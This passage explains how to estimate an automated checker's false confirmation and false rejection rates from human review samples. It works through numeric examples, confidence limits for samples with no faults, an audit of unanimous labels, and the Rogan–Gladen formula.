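People can estimate the remaining error rate by reviewing a random sample of approved items. To measure how many faults the checker caught and how many sound items it rejected, they also have to review rejected items.

Suppose a checker approves 900 of 1,000 items. People review a random sample of 100 approved items and find that 3 are faulty. They also review all 100 rejected items and find that 60 are faulty and 40 are sound.

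| | Approved items | Rejected items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | about 27 | 60 | about 87 |
| Sound | about 873 | 40 | about 913 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The checker approved about 27 of 87 faulty items, a false confirmation rate of 31%. It rejected about 4% of the sound ones (40/913).

These estimates are rough. Finding 3 faults in 100 items is compatible with a true fault rate from 0.6% to 8.5% (at 95% confidence), so the false confirmation rate could be from about 9% to 56%. Reviewing more of the approved items would narrow this range.

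A sample with no faults doesn't prove that the other items are sound. If a share p of the approved items is faulty, the probability of finding no faults in a random sample of n items is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If about 3% of the items were faulty, a random sample of 100 would contain no faults about 5% of the time. Finding no faults in 100 items therefore rules out only error rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. For a large sample of n items, this limit is close to 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 items with no faults.

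In Scarinci and colleagues' audit, the auditor checked 100 unanimous labels and found no errors. Up to 3% of the dataset's roughly 4,600 unanimous labels, or about 140, could still be wrong. The researchers' confidence interval for the accuracy of the whole dataset, 96.7% to 99.0%, leaves out this uncertainty because they treated the error rate of unanimous labels as exactly zero.

The 3% limit also assumes that reviewers recognize every fault they see. If they recognize only 80%, the limit rises to about 3.7%. If they have to rely on an answer key that is wrong, even a very large sample won't reveal the error. Items made from the same question are likely to share faults, so 100 items from 100 different questions are more informative than 100 items from 50 questions.

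Sometimes a builder already knows a checker's error rates from an earlier test and wants to estimate how many items in a new dataset are faulty. The formula given earlier for a single validator does this. Epidemiologists know it as the Rogan–Gladen formula and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Written in terms of rejections, it is

share of faulty items = (share rejected − false rejection rate) / (detection rate − false rejection rate)

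The detection rate is 1 minus the false confirmation rate.

Suppose that in the earlier test, a checker rejected 70 of 100 faulty items and 8 of 200 sound ones. Its detection rate is 70% and its false rejection rate is 4%. If it now rejects 8% of 5,000 new items, the estimated share of faulty items is

(0.08 − 0.04) / (0.70 − 0.04) = 6.1%

That is about 303 items, of which the checker should have caught about 212 and missed 91. It approved 4,600 items, so the remaining error rate is about 2.0%.

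The result is sensitive to the false rejection rate when faults are rare. Rejecting 8 of 200 sound items is compatible with a true rate from about 2.0% to 7.7%. Across that range, the estimated share of faulty items falls from 8.8% to 0.5%, even if the other numbers are exact. The formula also holds only if the checker's error rates are the same on the new items as in the earlier test. If the new questions are harder, the builder should have people review a random sample of them.
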